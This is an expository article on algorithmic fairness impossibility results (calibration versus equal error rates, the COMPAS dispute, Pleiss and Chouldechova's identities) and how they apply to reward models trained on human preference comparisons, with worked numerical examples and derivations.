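# What Impossibility Results from Algorithmic Fairness Imply for Reward Model Design

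## Reward models, annotator groups and the fairness criteria

A reward model gives a numerical score to a response to a prompt. Developers train it on human judgments, most often people's choices between two responses, and then use its scores to train or filter a language model. Algorithmic fairness is the study, in computer science and statistics, of when a score, or a decision based on a score, treats different groups of people alike. Researchers have defined several exact criteria for this and proved that some of them cannot hold together except in special cases. Their theorems concern scores that predict a fact about a person, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan. A reward model approximates the judgments of people who differ in religion, country, age and many other ways, so the same theorems might limit it too.

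The conflict between criteria became widely known in 2016 through a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that scores how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. In *Machine Bias*, the American newsroom ProPublica called the tool biased against Black people. Its companion analysis, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, compared error rates among 7,214 defendants in Broward County, Florida. Among those who did not reoffend within two years, the tool had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as higher risk. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants as low risk. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, rejected the charge in its *Response to ProPublica*. According to *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026), it defended the score by a different criterion, calibration, which requires that Black and white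 defendants with the same score reoffend at the same rate. ProPublica's own counts roughly support this defence, since 63% of the Black defendants and 59% of the white defendants rated higher risk did reoffend.

### From a choice to a score

Most reward models are part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes RLHF as one of several training stages that follow a language model's initial training on text. RLHF begins with comparisons between replies. Suppose a user writes that they have to give a presentation tomorrow and are panicking. One reply tells them to practise a few times and stop overthinking it. Another sympathizes and suggests a single run-through and some rest. An annotator picks one, and the prompt goes into the dataset with the chosen reply and the rejected reply.

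Developers then take a language model and add a small final layer, so that it outputs one number, r(x, y), for a prompt x and a response y. To connect these numbers with the annotators' choices they use the Bradley-Terry model, a rule that dates from 1952. It says that the probability of preferring one response to another is the logistic function of the difference between their scores:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂, given x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

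If the sympathetic reply scores 2 and the blunt one scores 1, the model predicts that a judge will choose the sympathetic reply about 73% of the time, since σ(2 − 1) ≈ 0.73. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same prediction, because it depends only on the difference between the scores.

Training consists in adjusting the model until the recorded choices become as probable as possible. For each comparison the loss, which training tries to make small, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice the annotator actually made:

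loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

With the scores above, the loss is 0.31 if the annotator picked the sympathetic reply and 1.31 if they picked the blunt one. If ten annotators judge the same two replies and seven prefer the sympathetic one, the average loss is lowest when the predicted probability of preferring the sympathetic reply is 0.7, which corresponds to a score difference of about 0.85. The loss is the same whichever seven annotators they were. Some pipelines also discard the split. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) lists aggregation as a separate step, at which developers may apply majority rule, and a vote of seven to three is then recorded only as a win for the sympathetic reply.

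The best-known use of the finished reward model is to train a policy, the language model that is to learn from the scores. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning shifts the policy toward responses that score well. Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, give the standard objective:

maximize E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(policy ‖ reference model)

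Here E is the average over prompts and the policy's responses. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, usually the policy's starting point, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalized.

Reward models can also be used without reinforcement learning. In best-of-N sampling, a system draws N responses to a prompt and returns the one the reward model scores highest, leaving the language model unchanged. In rejection sampling, developers draw many responses, keep the top-scoring ones and fine-tune the language model on those. A reward model can also filter out every response that scores below a cut-off.

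Some of these uses compare scores only within a prompt, while others compare them across prompts. Lambert works through an example with five prompts and four responses to each. Keeping the best response to each prompt puts one response per prompt in the new training set, while keeping the five highest-scoring responses overall includes two for the third prompt and none for the fifth. But the reward model's training loss compares only responses to the same prompt, so it doesn't determine how scores for different prompts should compare. A filter with a fixed cut-off has the same weakness. It also most resembles COMPAS, where ProPublica counted every score above 4 on a ten-point scale as higher risk.

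### Three meanings of "group"

A claim that a reward model treats groups unequally can be about three different sets of people.

The groups in a fairness criterion may be annotator groups, which are sets of people who supply labels and share a trait. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues had 1,095 participants in the United States and Germany rate responses from a common pool. Men rated the responses as 18% less toxic than women did.

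They may instead be the system's users, who need not have labelled any data. Choi and colleagues give the example of an educational chatbot whose advice should not depend on the student's gender but may reasonably depend on the student's age.

The groups may also be the people a text is about. Another example from Choi and colleagues is the prompt "Who is better at maths, Alice, Bob, or unknown?" An answer that favours Bob because he is a man wrongs women whether or not any woman labelled the training data or typed the question. The textbook chapter *Whose?* makes a related distinction between direct users, who supply preference data, and affected parties, who live with the results. In its running example of an AI assistant for peer review, reviewers train the assistant and authors receive the reviews. A fairness analysis that covers only the reviewers can miss harm to the authors.

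A result about one of these sets of people need not hold for another, because the reward model's input may identify the members of one set but not the other. Alice's name is part of the prompt, so a reward model can give different scores to otherwise identical sentences about Alice and Bob. The annotator's sex is not part of the prompt, so unless developers add it, the model has to give a response the same score whoever judges it. If women find a certain kind of joke offensive and men do not, a reward model could pass a check for bias by subject, by scoring jokes about Alice and Bob alike, and still match the men's judgment on every joke.

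### The criteria on one small table

The criteria come from the older setting, in which each case has a score S, a true label Y (1 for positive, 0 for negative) and a group G. In an invented example, two groups have 100 cases each, and the score has only two values, 0.8 and 0.2.

| | Group A, score 0.8 | Group A, score 0.2 | Group B, score 0.8 | Group B, score 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive label | 40 | 10 | 16 | 16 |
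| Negative label | 10 | 40 | 4 | 64 |
| All cases | 50 | 50 | 20 | 80 |

The base rate is the share of positive labels in a group, P(Y = 1 | G = g). It is 50% in group A and 32% in group B.

Calibration within groups requires that among cases from a group that have the score s, a fraction s have the positive label, and that this holds for every group:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = g) = s

The scores in the table are calibrated within each group. In group A, 40 of the 50 cases with score 0.8 are positive, and in group B, 16 of 20 are. At score 0.2, the counts are 10 of 50 and 16 of 80. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) argue for calibration in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* on the grounds that if the same score went with different rates of positive labels in the two groups, a decision-maker would have a clear incentive to treat people with equal scores differently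 according to their group.

Sufficiency asks for slightly less. A given score must go with the same rate of positive labels in every group, but the rate need not equal the score:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = B)

If the scores 0.8 and 0.2 are renamed "9" and "3", the table still satisfies sufficiency, but it is no longer calibrated, because no proportion can equal 9. A ten-point scale like that of COMPAS can be calibrated only in the looser sense of satisfying sufficiency, unless its points are first converted into probabilities.

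Separation, also called equalized odds, turns the condition around. It fixes the true label and requires that scores have the same distribution in every group:

P(S = s | Y = y, G = A) = P(S = s | Y = y, G = B)

The table fails this criterion. Of the positive cases, 80% in group A (40 of 50) have the high score, but only 50% in group B (16 of 32). Of the negative cases, 20% in group A and about 6% in group B have the high score. If a high score leads to some decision, these shares are the decision's true positive and false positive rates, so group A has the higher false positive rate and group B the higher false negative rate. ProPublica's complaint was mainly about this kind of difference in error rates.

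The balance conditions are a weaker form of separation. They ask only for equal average scores within each true label:

E[S | Y = 1, G = A] = E[S | Y = 1, G = B], and likewise for Y = 0

The positive cases average 0.68 in group A and 0.50 in group B, and the negative cases average 0.32 and about 0.24, so the table fails both conditions. Balance is weaker than separation because it compares only the average scores, not their distributions. If every positive case in one group scored 0.5 while those in the other group split evenly between 0.2 and 0.8, the averages would be equal even though the distributions differed.

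Independence, or demographic parity, leaves the labels out altogether:

P(S = s | G = A) = P(S = s | G = B)

Half of group A and a fifth of group B have the high score, so independence fails as well. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that in risk assessment this criterion is often neither feasible nor desirable. If a disease is more common in one group, a medical test for it should come back positive more often in that group.

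Accuracy parity, finally, compares how often the score leads to the right answer. Let D be the decision that treats a score of 0.8 as positive and a score of 0.2 as negative. The criterion is:

P(D = Y | G = A) = P(D = Y | G = B)

Accuracy is 80% for both groups, but group A's 20 mistakes are 10 false positives and 10 false negatives, while group B's are 4 false positives and 16 false negatives. Equal accuracy can therefore hide large differences in the kinds of error each group receives. ProPublica's counts show a similar pattern. COMPAS was right about 64% of Black defendants and 67% of white defendants, whose base rates were 51% and 39%, but its errors were more often false positives for Black defendants and false negatives for white defendants. For a reward model, accuracy parity means that the model's scores match each group's own preferences equally often. A group's accuracy can be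 measured as the share of its comparisons in which the response the annotator chose has the higher score.

Kleinberg and colleagues proved that calibration within groups and both balance conditions can all hold at once only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect, so the failures in the table are not peculiar to the numbers chosen.

### What stands in for the defendant

In the COMPAS example, the case, label and group are easy to identify. Each case is a defendant, the label is whether the police arrested that defendant for a new offence within two years, and the group is the defendant's race as the sheriff's office recorded it. Arrest is an imperfect proxy for crime, but it is a single event that happens after the score is given, and two people who look it up will find the same answer.

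Choi and colleagues treat reward modeling as binary classification, which lets them apply the fairness criteria unchanged. Each case is a pair of responses, and the label Y equals 1 when the reward model gives the higher score to the response that the human preferred. The label therefore depends on the model being evaluated, whereas in a risk assessment it is a fact determined separately from the score.

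One could take the annotator's choice as the outcome. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns, however, that preference data are not ground truth in the way that the labels of a mathematical dataset are, since a labeler may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. In the study by Ali and colleagues, annotators who rated the same response gave it different ratings in about 85% of cases. *Diverging Preferences*, a study of preference datasets, found that most disagreements came from factors such as underspecified tasks and differences in response style, and that standard Bradley-Terry training fails to account for them. Adding more annotators does not produce a neutral fact either. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the single score that pooled comparisons yield reflects an aggregation rule that the sampling scheme, the label model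 and the loss function jointly produce.

What counts as the outcome depends on the annotators' role, and Coyne distinguishes three. Annotators may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for, so that the correct label is whatever the designers would have said and dissent is noise. They may supply evidence, either about a fact, such as whether an answer is true, or about what their community thinks, in which case the quantity to estimate is itself a proportion. Or they may have authority, as a representative sample of the public, to settle how the system should behave. The distinction matters for separation in particular, because error rates are defined against a correct outcome. If women as a group have authority over what counts as offensive and the reward model's scores follow the men's judgments instead, the model overrides the women's decision, and it is odd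 to call that mispredicting a fact.

The group is even harder to place. In Broward County, race was an attribute of the defendant. The parallel holds fairly well when the groups are the people a text is about. A joke about women, for example, is a case that belongs to a group through its subject, and somebody labels it offensive or harmless. But when the groups are made up of annotators, men and women can judge the same joke. The joke then belongs to neither group, though their verdicts on it may differ. A group's base rate is how often its members approve of what they see, which is a fact about the annotators. If the response corresponds to the defendant, it is therefore unclear what its group is and whose verdict counts as the outcome.

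## Why calibration and equal error rates cannot both hold

This difficulty does not arise with risk scores, because each defendant has one recorded race and one recorded outcome. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that, in this setting, a score can satisfy calibration within groups and both balance conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect, with every positive case scored 1 and every negative case scored 0.

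### The proof

The proof uses only averages. When scores are calibrated, each score equals the share of positive cases among the cases that receive it. A group's scores therefore add up to its number of positive cases, and its average score equals its base rate. In the previous section's table, group B has 32 positive cases, and its scores add up to 20 × 0.8 + 80 × 0.2 = 32.

Now split each group by label. Let p_A and p_B be the groups' base rates, y the average score of the positive cases and x the average score of the negative cases. Under the balance conditions, y and x are the same in both groups. By the law of total expectation, a group's average score is the average of y and x, weighted by the shares of positive and negative cases:

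p_A = p_A · y + (1 − p_A) · x

p_B = p_B · y + (1 − p_B) · x

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

p_A − p_B = (p_A − p_B) · (y − x)

If the base rates differ, we can divide by p_A − p_B to get y − x = 1. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so y must be 1 and x must be 0. Since y is the average score of the positive cases and x is the average score of the negative cases, every positive case must score 1 and every negative case must score 0.

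The argument holds however the score is computed, whether by a judge's guess or a neural network, and whether or not it uses group membership. It also holds without full calibration. Matsui Smola and Smola point out that the same subtraction works if the average score misses the base rate by an equal amount in both groups, as when the score is ten points too high for everyone. They credit this version to the philosopher Rush Stewart and colleagues.

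The theorem's two exceptions, perfect prediction and equal base rates, are of little help. Perfect prediction is rare. When base rates are equal, a score that gives everyone the base rate satisfies all three conditions but doesn't distinguish between cases. More informative scores may satisfy them too, usually with some loss of accuracy. Kleinberg and colleagues show that the most accurate score gives each case its own probability of being positive. That score is calibrated but not necessarily balanced.

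The table also shows that closing one gap between the groups can widen another. Suppose better data raise the average score of group B's positive cases from 0.50 to group A's 0.68 while the score stays calibrated. Group B's negative cases must then average 0.32 × (1 − 0.68) / 0.68, or about 0.15. This closes the gap between the groups' positive cases but roughly doubles the gap between their negative cases, from about 0.08 to 0.17.

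### What the approximate version rules out

No real dataset will show exactly equal averages, so the approximate version of the theorem matters more in practice. Kleinberg and colleagues let each of the three equalities be off by a relative error of ε. They prove that one of two things must then be true: the base rates differ by at most f(ε), or the positive cases in both groups score at least 1 − f(ε) on average, where

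f(ε) = √ε · max(1, 3√ε + 3/4)

For an error of 1%, f is about 0.105. Groups with base rates of 0.50 and 0.32 can meet all three conditions to within 1% only if their positive cases have an average score of at least 0.895, which requires a very good predictor. For an error of 5%, f is about 0.32, which is larger than the difference between the base rates, so the theorem does not restrict these two groups.

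Matsui Smola and Smola derive a sharper relation. Call 1 minus the average score of the positive cases the generalized false negative rate (FNR), and the average score of the negative cases the generalized false positive rate (FPR). If the score takes only the values 0 and 1, these are the ordinary error rates. Let d₁ be the positive cases' average in group A minus that in group B, and let d₀ be the same difference for the negative cases. For a calibrated score,

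p_B · d₁ + (1 − p_B) · d₀ = (p_A − p_B) · (FNR_A + FPR_A)

In the table, both sides come to about 0.115. The left side is a weighted average of the two balance gaps, and the right side is the difference in base rates multiplied by how inaccurate the score is for group A. Developers of a calibrated score can shrink the right side only by predicting better or by working with groups whose base rates are closer. If they can do neither, they can only choose how to divide the imbalance between positive and negative cases. But the right side may already be small. With base rates of 0.50 and 0.45 and the same accuracy for group A, it is 0.032, and an average gap of that size may be acceptable.

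### The same conflict for yes-or-no decisions

A court or a bank usually acts on a cut-off, so the relevant errors are those of a decision. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova derived the corresponding result in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017). It uses the positive predictive value (PPV), which is the share of flagged cases that really are positive. With p for a group's base rate, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, write her identity as

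FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Counting cases shows how the FPR depends on the base rate when the PPV and FNR are fixed. Suppose a decision has a PPV of 0.7 and an FNR of 0.3, and a group of 100 cases has a base rate of 0.5. The decision flags 35 of the 50 positive cases. Those 35 are 70% of all flagged cases, so it flags 50 in total, and 15 of them are negative. The group has 50 negative cases, so the FPR is 0.30. If the base rate is 0.3 instead, the decision flags 21 of the 30 positive cases and 30 cases in total. The other 9 flagged cases are among the 70 negative cases, so the FPR is about 0.13.

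A flag is thus equally reliable in both groups, and the decision misses positive cases equally often in both, but a negative case in the first group is more than twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as one in the second. The ratio between the false positive rates is 7 to 3, the same as the ratio between the groups' odds of being positive, p/(1 − p). It does not change for any shared PPV below 1 and any shared FNR below 1.

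Imperfect prediction can also be an exception. A decision rule that flags 40% of the positive cases in each group and no negative cases has a PPV of 1, an FNR of 0.6 and an FPR of 0 in both groups. But when base rates differ, unflagged cases can't be equally likely to be positive in both groups. With this rule, 37.5% of unflagged cases are positive in a group with a base rate of 0.5, compared with about 20% in a group with a base rate of 0.3.

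Equal PPV is also a different requirement from calibration, so a developer who has demonstrated calibration has not shown that PPV is equal at the cut-off in use. When a score is calibrated, the PPV is the average score of the cases above the cut-off. If one group's flagged cases mostly score 0.9 and the other's mostly score 0.6, the score can be calibrated within each group while flags are much less reliable in the second.

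### Independence, separation and sufficiency in pairs

According to Matsui Smola and Smola, researchers on educational and employment tests proposed several definitions of fairness in the 1960s and 1970s and showed that these could not all hold at once. In the modern form of the result, any two of independence, separation and sufficiency conflict when base rates differ, though how badly depends on the pair.

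| Pair | What a score that satisfies both must be like | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Separation and sufficiency | Perfect, though its values may have other names | 1 for positive cases, 0 for negative cases |
| Independence and separation | Unrelated to the label | The same score for everyone |
| Independence and sufficiency | No such score exists | None |

The conflict between separation and sufficiency is closely related to the Kleinberg theorem. Suppose a score satisfies both conditions. Replacing each of its values with the rate of positive labels among cases with that value gives a score that is calibrated within each group. The new score still satisfies separation, because relabelling the values cannot make equal distributions unequal. By the earlier proof, the relabelled score must be perfect.

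For independence and separation, apply the law of total probability to each score value s:

P(S = s | G = g) = p_g · P(S = s | Y = 1) + (1 − p_g) · P(S = s | Y = 0)

Under separation, the two probabilities on the right do not depend on the group, and under independence, neither does the left side. Subtracting one group's equation from the other's gives (p_A − p_B) · (P(S = s | Y = 1) − P(S = s | Y = 0)) = 0. If p_A and p_B differ, every score value must be equally common among positive and negative cases, so the score carries no information about the label.

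This step depends on the label having only two values. Suppose there are three, and that one group is 25% bad, 50% fair and 25% good, while the other is 40% bad, 20% fair and 40% good. A score that is high for none of the bad cases, half of the fair ones and all of the good ones in both groups satisfies separation. It also satisfies independence, because it is high for half of each group, and it is still informative about the label.

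No score can satisfy both independence and sufficiency when base rates differ. Under sufficiency, relabeling the score values as before makes each group's average score equal its base rate. Independence would make those averages equal, which contradicts the difference in base rates. Even a perfect score fails independence, because it is high more often in the group with the higher base rate, and a constant score fails sufficiency, because the same value corresponds to a different rate of positive labels in each group.

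Matsui Smola and Smola also show that, when base rates differ, approximately satisfying both independence and separation limits how well a decision can distinguish positive from negative cases. Their bound uses the gap between the groups' selection rates plus the larger of the gaps in their true and false positive rates. In each group, the true positive rate can exceed the false positive rate by at most this sum divided by the difference in base rates. With base rates of 0.5 and 0.3, the sum must be at least 0.12 for a decision that catches 80% of positive cases and wrongly flags 20% of negative ones. If that decision's error rates are equal across groups, the selection rates differ by 0.12.

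### Keeping calibration and equalizing one cost

If calibration is indispensable, how much of equal error rates can a developer still have? Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, give an exact answer: one constraint's worth. Their argument is geometric. Plot each group's score as a point, with its generalized false positive rate on the horizontal axis and its generalized false negative rate on the vertical axis. For a calibrated score, the equation p = p · y + (1 − p) · x from the proof above becomes

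FNR = (1 − p)/p × FPR

This is a straight line through the origin, and its slope depends only on the base rate. The perfect score is at the origin. The score that gives every member the group's base rate is at the far end, and no calibrated score does worse. For the two groups in the table, the slopes are 1 and about 2.1. Equal error rates would require both groups to be at the same point, but two lines with different slopes meet only at the origin, so only a perfect score can be calibrated and have equal error rates for both groups, as the Kleinberg theorem states.

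Pleiss and colleagues therefore replace the two equalities by one. They define a cost, a · FPR + b · FNR, whose weights may differ between groups, and require only that the two groups have the same cost. It could be the false positive rate alone, the false negative rate alone, or a mixture. Assume that the score for the worse-served group is already as good as the data allow. Equality is then possible only if the better-served group's cost rises. The method keeps each member's own score with probability 1 − α and otherwise substitutes the group's base rate, where

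α = (cost of the worse-served group − cost of the better-served group) / (cost of giving everyone in the better-served group its base rate − cost of the better-served group)

Calibration still holds because the members whose scores are replaced are a random sample of the group, so the share of positive cases among them is the base rate.

If the cost is the sum of the two error rates, group A in the table has a cost of 0.64 and group B about 0.74. Giving everyone in group A the score 0.5 would raise its cost to 1. The formula gives an α of about 0.26, so roughly a quarter of group A, chosen at random, would get the score 0.5 instead of their individual scores. The two groups would then have equal costs but different error rates. Group A would have a rate of 0.37 for both kinds of error, while group B would have about 0.24 for false positives and 0.50 for false negatives. If the developer asks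 for equal false negative rates instead, α is exactly 1, and everyone in group A gets the score 0.5.

No α is large enough if the worse-served group's cost is higher than the better-served group's would be with no individual information. In that case, calibration and the equal-cost constraint cannot both hold. Pleiss and colleagues found this on the COMPAS data when they tried to equalize false positive rates. On a dataset of adults' incomes, they could equalize false negative rates for men and women, but the gap in false positive rates widened. The constraint did little harm only on a heart-disease dataset, where the groups were middle-aged and older patients and missed diagnoses were weighted three times as heavily as false alarms. The two groups' costs in that dataset were nearly equal before the constraint was applied.

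A second equal-cost constraint restores the impossibility. If calibrated scores for two groups with different base rates have equal costs under two genuinely different cost functions, the scores for both groups must be perfect.

Pleiss and colleagues acknowledge that their own method is unattractive because it helps nobody in the worse-served group and harms randomly chosen members of the other group. Another algorithm might spread the harm more evenly, but under their assumptions none can reduce the errors while satisfying the same constraints. For COMPAS, they recommend improving the predictions for Black defendants with more data or better features. *No-Free-Fairness* (Than, 2026) derives a similar limit without requiring calibration. If the lowest achievable average loss for some subgroup is c, then any rule with equal average losses for that subgroup and everyone else has an overall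 average loss of at least c. Equality is always possible at the hardest group's loss, but equality at a lower loss requires making that group easier to predict.

### How much a small tolerance buys

Bell and colleagues object that practitioners seldom need exact equality. They argue that a difference of 2, 5 or even 10 percentage points between the groups' false positive rates may be acceptable, depending on the application. They report that once each criterion has some slack, models satisfying three criteria at once are "abundant, rather than rare."

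Chouldechova's identity shows how allowing small differences in PPV and FNR between groups can narrow the gap in false positive rates. If the base rates are 0.4 and 0.3, and both groups have a PPV of 0.7 and an FNR of 0.3, the false positive rates are 0.20 and 0.13, seven points apart. If the group with the higher base rate instead has a PPV of 0.725 and an FNR of 0.325, and the other group has 0.675 and 0.275, the false positive rates become 0.17 and 0.15. Each of the three measures then differs by at most five points between the groups. With base rates of 0.5 and 0.3, the same adjustment leaves the false positive rates more than ten points apart. Doubling the adjustment, so that PPV and FNR each differ by ten points, reduces that gap to about four points.

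In part of their analysis, Bell and colleagues obtain a closed formula for an easier case, where accuracy replaces PPV alongside the false positive and false negative rates. These three quantities can be exactly equal across groups even when base rates differ and prediction is imperfect. For example, if a decision is wrong about 20% of the positive cases and 20% of the negative cases, its accuracy is 80% whatever the base rate. Allowing a tolerance therefore only adds to the exact solutions that already exist. With PPV, the only exact solutions are the degenerate ones, and Bell and colleagues rely on computation instead of a formula.

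Even if a combination of rates satisfies the identity, the data may not support a model that attains it, so the experiments are stronger evidence than the algebra. Bell and colleagues searched for models on five real datasets and found ones that met all three criteria within a small margin. They also found that a tighter limit on how many people a decision may select, such as a fixed number of loans or interviews, can make more models feasible. Rodolfa and colleagues, whom they cite, had earlier equalized false negative rates in four public-policy problems with a negligible loss of PPV, and suspected that such limits were the reason.

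A decision that flags few people produces few false positives in either group, which keeps the difference between the groups' false positive rates small. With base rates of 0.5 and 0.3, a PPV of 0.7 and an FNR of 0.9, the false positive rates are about 4% and 2%, within a five-point tolerance. The ratio between them is still 7 to 3, so whether the groups count as equally treated depends on whether one subtracts the rates or divides them. Than argues for ratios because differences can hide disproportionate harm when risks are low, though a ratio can also make a disparity look large when it affects almost nobody.

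None of this contradicts Kleinberg and colleagues, whose approximate theorem allows it at tolerances of this size. But it does mean that the impossibility is not a good reason to look at only one criterion. *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility* (Hsu and colleagues, 2022) uses integer programming to search systematically for adjustments to an existing classifier's outputs that bring it as close as possible to demographic parity, equalized odds and equal predictive values together. *Mapping the Tradeoffs and Limitations of Algorithmic Fairness* (Benger and Ligett) studies the corresponding trade-off between sufficiency and separation, and quantifies violations with f-divergences, a family of measures of how much two distributions differ.

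### Why a longer checklist does not settle the matter

These results all concern particular combinations of criteria. Matsui Smola and Smola prove that no finite list of criteria, however long or well chosen, can establish that a model is fair. They call this the Pokémon theorem, after the slogan "gotta catch 'em all".

In their framework, a fairness criterion picks some function c of a person's data X and requires its average to be the same in both groups:

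E[c(X) | G = A] = E[c(X) | G = B]

Demographic parity for a decision fits this form, with c equal to 1 for people the decision selects and 0 for everyone else. Equal error rates also fit if the averages are over people with the same true label. By the theorem, if the two groups' data have different distributions, the groups will violate some other criterion even when they satisfy every criterion on a finite list.

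The proof uses a kernel, a function that measures how similar two people's data are, to assign each distribution a vector called its mean embedding. If the kernel is "characteristic", different distributions always have different vectors. Let δ be the difference between the two groups' vectors, which is not zero because the distributions differ. Each criterion corresponds to a direction in the same space, and the gap it measures is the inner product of that direction with δ, so a criterion is satisfied when its direction is at right angles to δ. If every criterion on the list is satisfied, then δ itself is a direction not on the list, and the criterion in that direction measures a gap greater than zero.

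Unlike the older theorems, this one doesn't require the base rates to differ. However, it rules out every finite list of criteria only if the data can take infinitely many values. When a score has only two possible values, as in the table, one check is enough to test for independence, because two groups with the same share of high scores have the same score distribution. For data with d possible values, d − 1 well-chosen criteria are enough. The framework covers two groups and a yes-or-no outcome, but not criteria about individuals or causes.

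The theorem's most consequential assumption is its standard of fairness, which requires passing every possible criterion. Two groups can do so only if their data have identical distributions, and hardly any two groups of people meet that condition. If men and women phrase their loan applications differently, they will fail some criterion even if the lender's decisions ignore phrasing. Matsui Smola and Smola grant that whether a detected difference matters for a decision depends on the use case, and that a limited class of criteria can be checked completely: if the averages of d features are equal across groups, so is the average of every weighted sum of those features. The theorem therefore supports a more modest conclusion than its slogan suggests. Satisfying a list of criteria guarantees only those criteria and whatever follows from them.

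A list of criteria can still cover most of the difference between two groups. Matsui Smola and Smola show that, in the worst case, the most effective criteria are those along which the pooled data vary most. In their tests, reducing the squared length of δ to 10% of its original value took 2 of these criteria on COMPAS, 12 on a dataset of adult incomes, and 30 on census data from California.

The older theorems reappear when the list of checks becomes infinite. Equal selection rates at every cut-off amount to independence, and equal error rates at every cut-off amount to separation. Sufficiency corresponds to another infinite family of checks, on scores and outcomes together. A developer who wants certainty about a score must therefore adopt one of these criteria in full, and adopting two leads to the pairwise conflicts. Matsui Smola and Smola conclude that their Pokémon theorem is in this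 sense the source of the classical ones. The logical link is looser, since their proofs of the exact conflicts use the law of total expectation and do not need the Pokémon theorem.

The connection is tighter for finite lists. If a calibrated score satisfies the best m criteria of separation, its average distance from the true label in each group is at most

1 / (√(m + 1) · |p_A − p_B|)

The more of these criteria a calibrated score satisfies, the closer it must come to perfect prediction, but the bound tightens slowly. If base rates differ by 0.2 and the score satisfies 99 criteria, it only has to be within 0.5 of perfect prediction. Giving everyone a score of 0.5 achieves that distance without using any information.

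## What changes when the label is a choice between two responses

Calibration and equal error rates conflict only when the groups' base rates differ. Developers can't choose the base rates in risk assessment, but they can in comparison data, where the base rate depends on the order in which they list the two responses.

The label Y is 1 if the annotator prefers the first of the two responses in a comparison. The score is the Bradley-Terry probability of that choice, S = σ(r(x, first) − r(x, second)). *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) uses the same positive label to calibrate open-source preference models. It groups pairs with similar predicted probabilities into bins, then replaces the predictions in each bin with the share of its pairs in which the first response won.

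Arguments below without a cited source are derived from the definitions already given, not taken from published work, and their numerical examples are invented.

### A base rate of one half in every group

If a coin toss decides which response to list first, the annotator's preferred response comes first half the time, so P(Y = 1 | G = g) = 1/2 for every group g, whatever its members prefer. For example, if group A prefers the longer response in 90% of comparisons, it prefers the first response in 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 50% of them. If group B prefers the longer response in only 20%, it still prefers the first response in 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 50%.

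When the order of responses is randomized, the share of comparisons in which the first-listed response is preferred will usually be within about three percentage points of one half in a sample of 1,000. Listing every pair once in each order makes the share exactly one half. The randomized order also has to be independent of the order in which annotators saw the responses. If one group tends to pick whichever response appears first on the screen, its base rate in display order might be 55%, and the developer has to shuffle the pairs again after annotation to bring it back to 50%.

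Comparisons in random order therefore fall under the theorem's equal-base-rate exception. But the base rates are equal because the order is random, which does not show that the groups are equally well served. If two jokes both offend women and neither offends men, a woman comparing them still has to pick one, and the base rate is still one half.

### The groups must be equally predictable

The balance conditions don't become automatic. For a calibrated score in a group with base rate p,

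E[S | Y = 1] = E[S · Y] / p = E[S²] / p

The first step is the definition of a conditional average. The second step uses calibration. Among the cases scored s, a fraction s have Y = 1, so a case scored s contributes s × s to E[S · Y] on average. The same second moment, E[S²], appears in the proof by Kleinberg and colleagues, and Pleiss and colleagues derive their generalized error rates from it.

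With p = 1/2, the average score is 2E[S²] when the annotator prefers the first response and 1 − 2E[S²] otherwise. Both averages depend only on E[S²], so the two balance conditions reduce to the single requirement that E[S²] be the same in every group. Since the average score is 1/2 in every group, this is equivalent to the scores having the same variance in every group. For a calibrated score, the average squared distance between score and label is 1/2 − E[S²], so the groups must also be equally predictable in the sense that this distance is the same in each.

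Suppose group A's calibrated scores are 0.9 or 0.1, and group B's are 0.7 or 0.3, each for half of the pairs. The distributions can differ like this only if the groups judged different pairs or the model takes the annotator's group as an input. When a member of group A prefers the first response, the score is 0.9 in 90% of cases and 0.1 in the rest, so the average is 0.82. In group B the average is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. When annotators prefer the second response, the averages are 0.18 and 0.42. Group A's average is therefore 0.24 higher than group B's when annotators prefer the first response, and 0.24 lower when they prefer the second.

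Separation is still a stricter condition than balance. Under calibration, P(S = s | Y = 1) = 2s · P(S = s), so the groups' scores have equal distributions within each label if and only if they have equal distributions overall, which is independence. A score that is calibrated within groups therefore satisfies both separation and independence or neither, whereas with unequal base rates any two of independence, separation and sufficiency conflict.

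The criteria for yes-or-no decisions simplify even further, to accuracy parity. Suppose the model predicts that the annotator prefers the first response whenever S is above 0.5. Swapping the two responses turns S into 1 − S and Y into 1 − Y, so a false positive in one order is a false negative in the other. The false positive rate, the false negative rate and the share of positive predictions that are wrong are then all equal to the overall error rate, which is 10% for group A and 30% for group B. ProPublica and Northpointe could not have had their dispute over data of this kind, because predictive values are equal across groups exactly when error rates are.

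Accuracy can still differ between groups when the balance conditions hold. Suppose one group's scores are always 0.8 or 0.2. In another group, 36% of pairs get a score of 1 or 0, which is always correct, and the other 64% get 0.5. Both groups have E[S²] = 0.34, so the balance conditions hold. If ties are broken by a coin toss, accuracy is 80% in the first group and 68% in the second.

### Why one group is harder to predict

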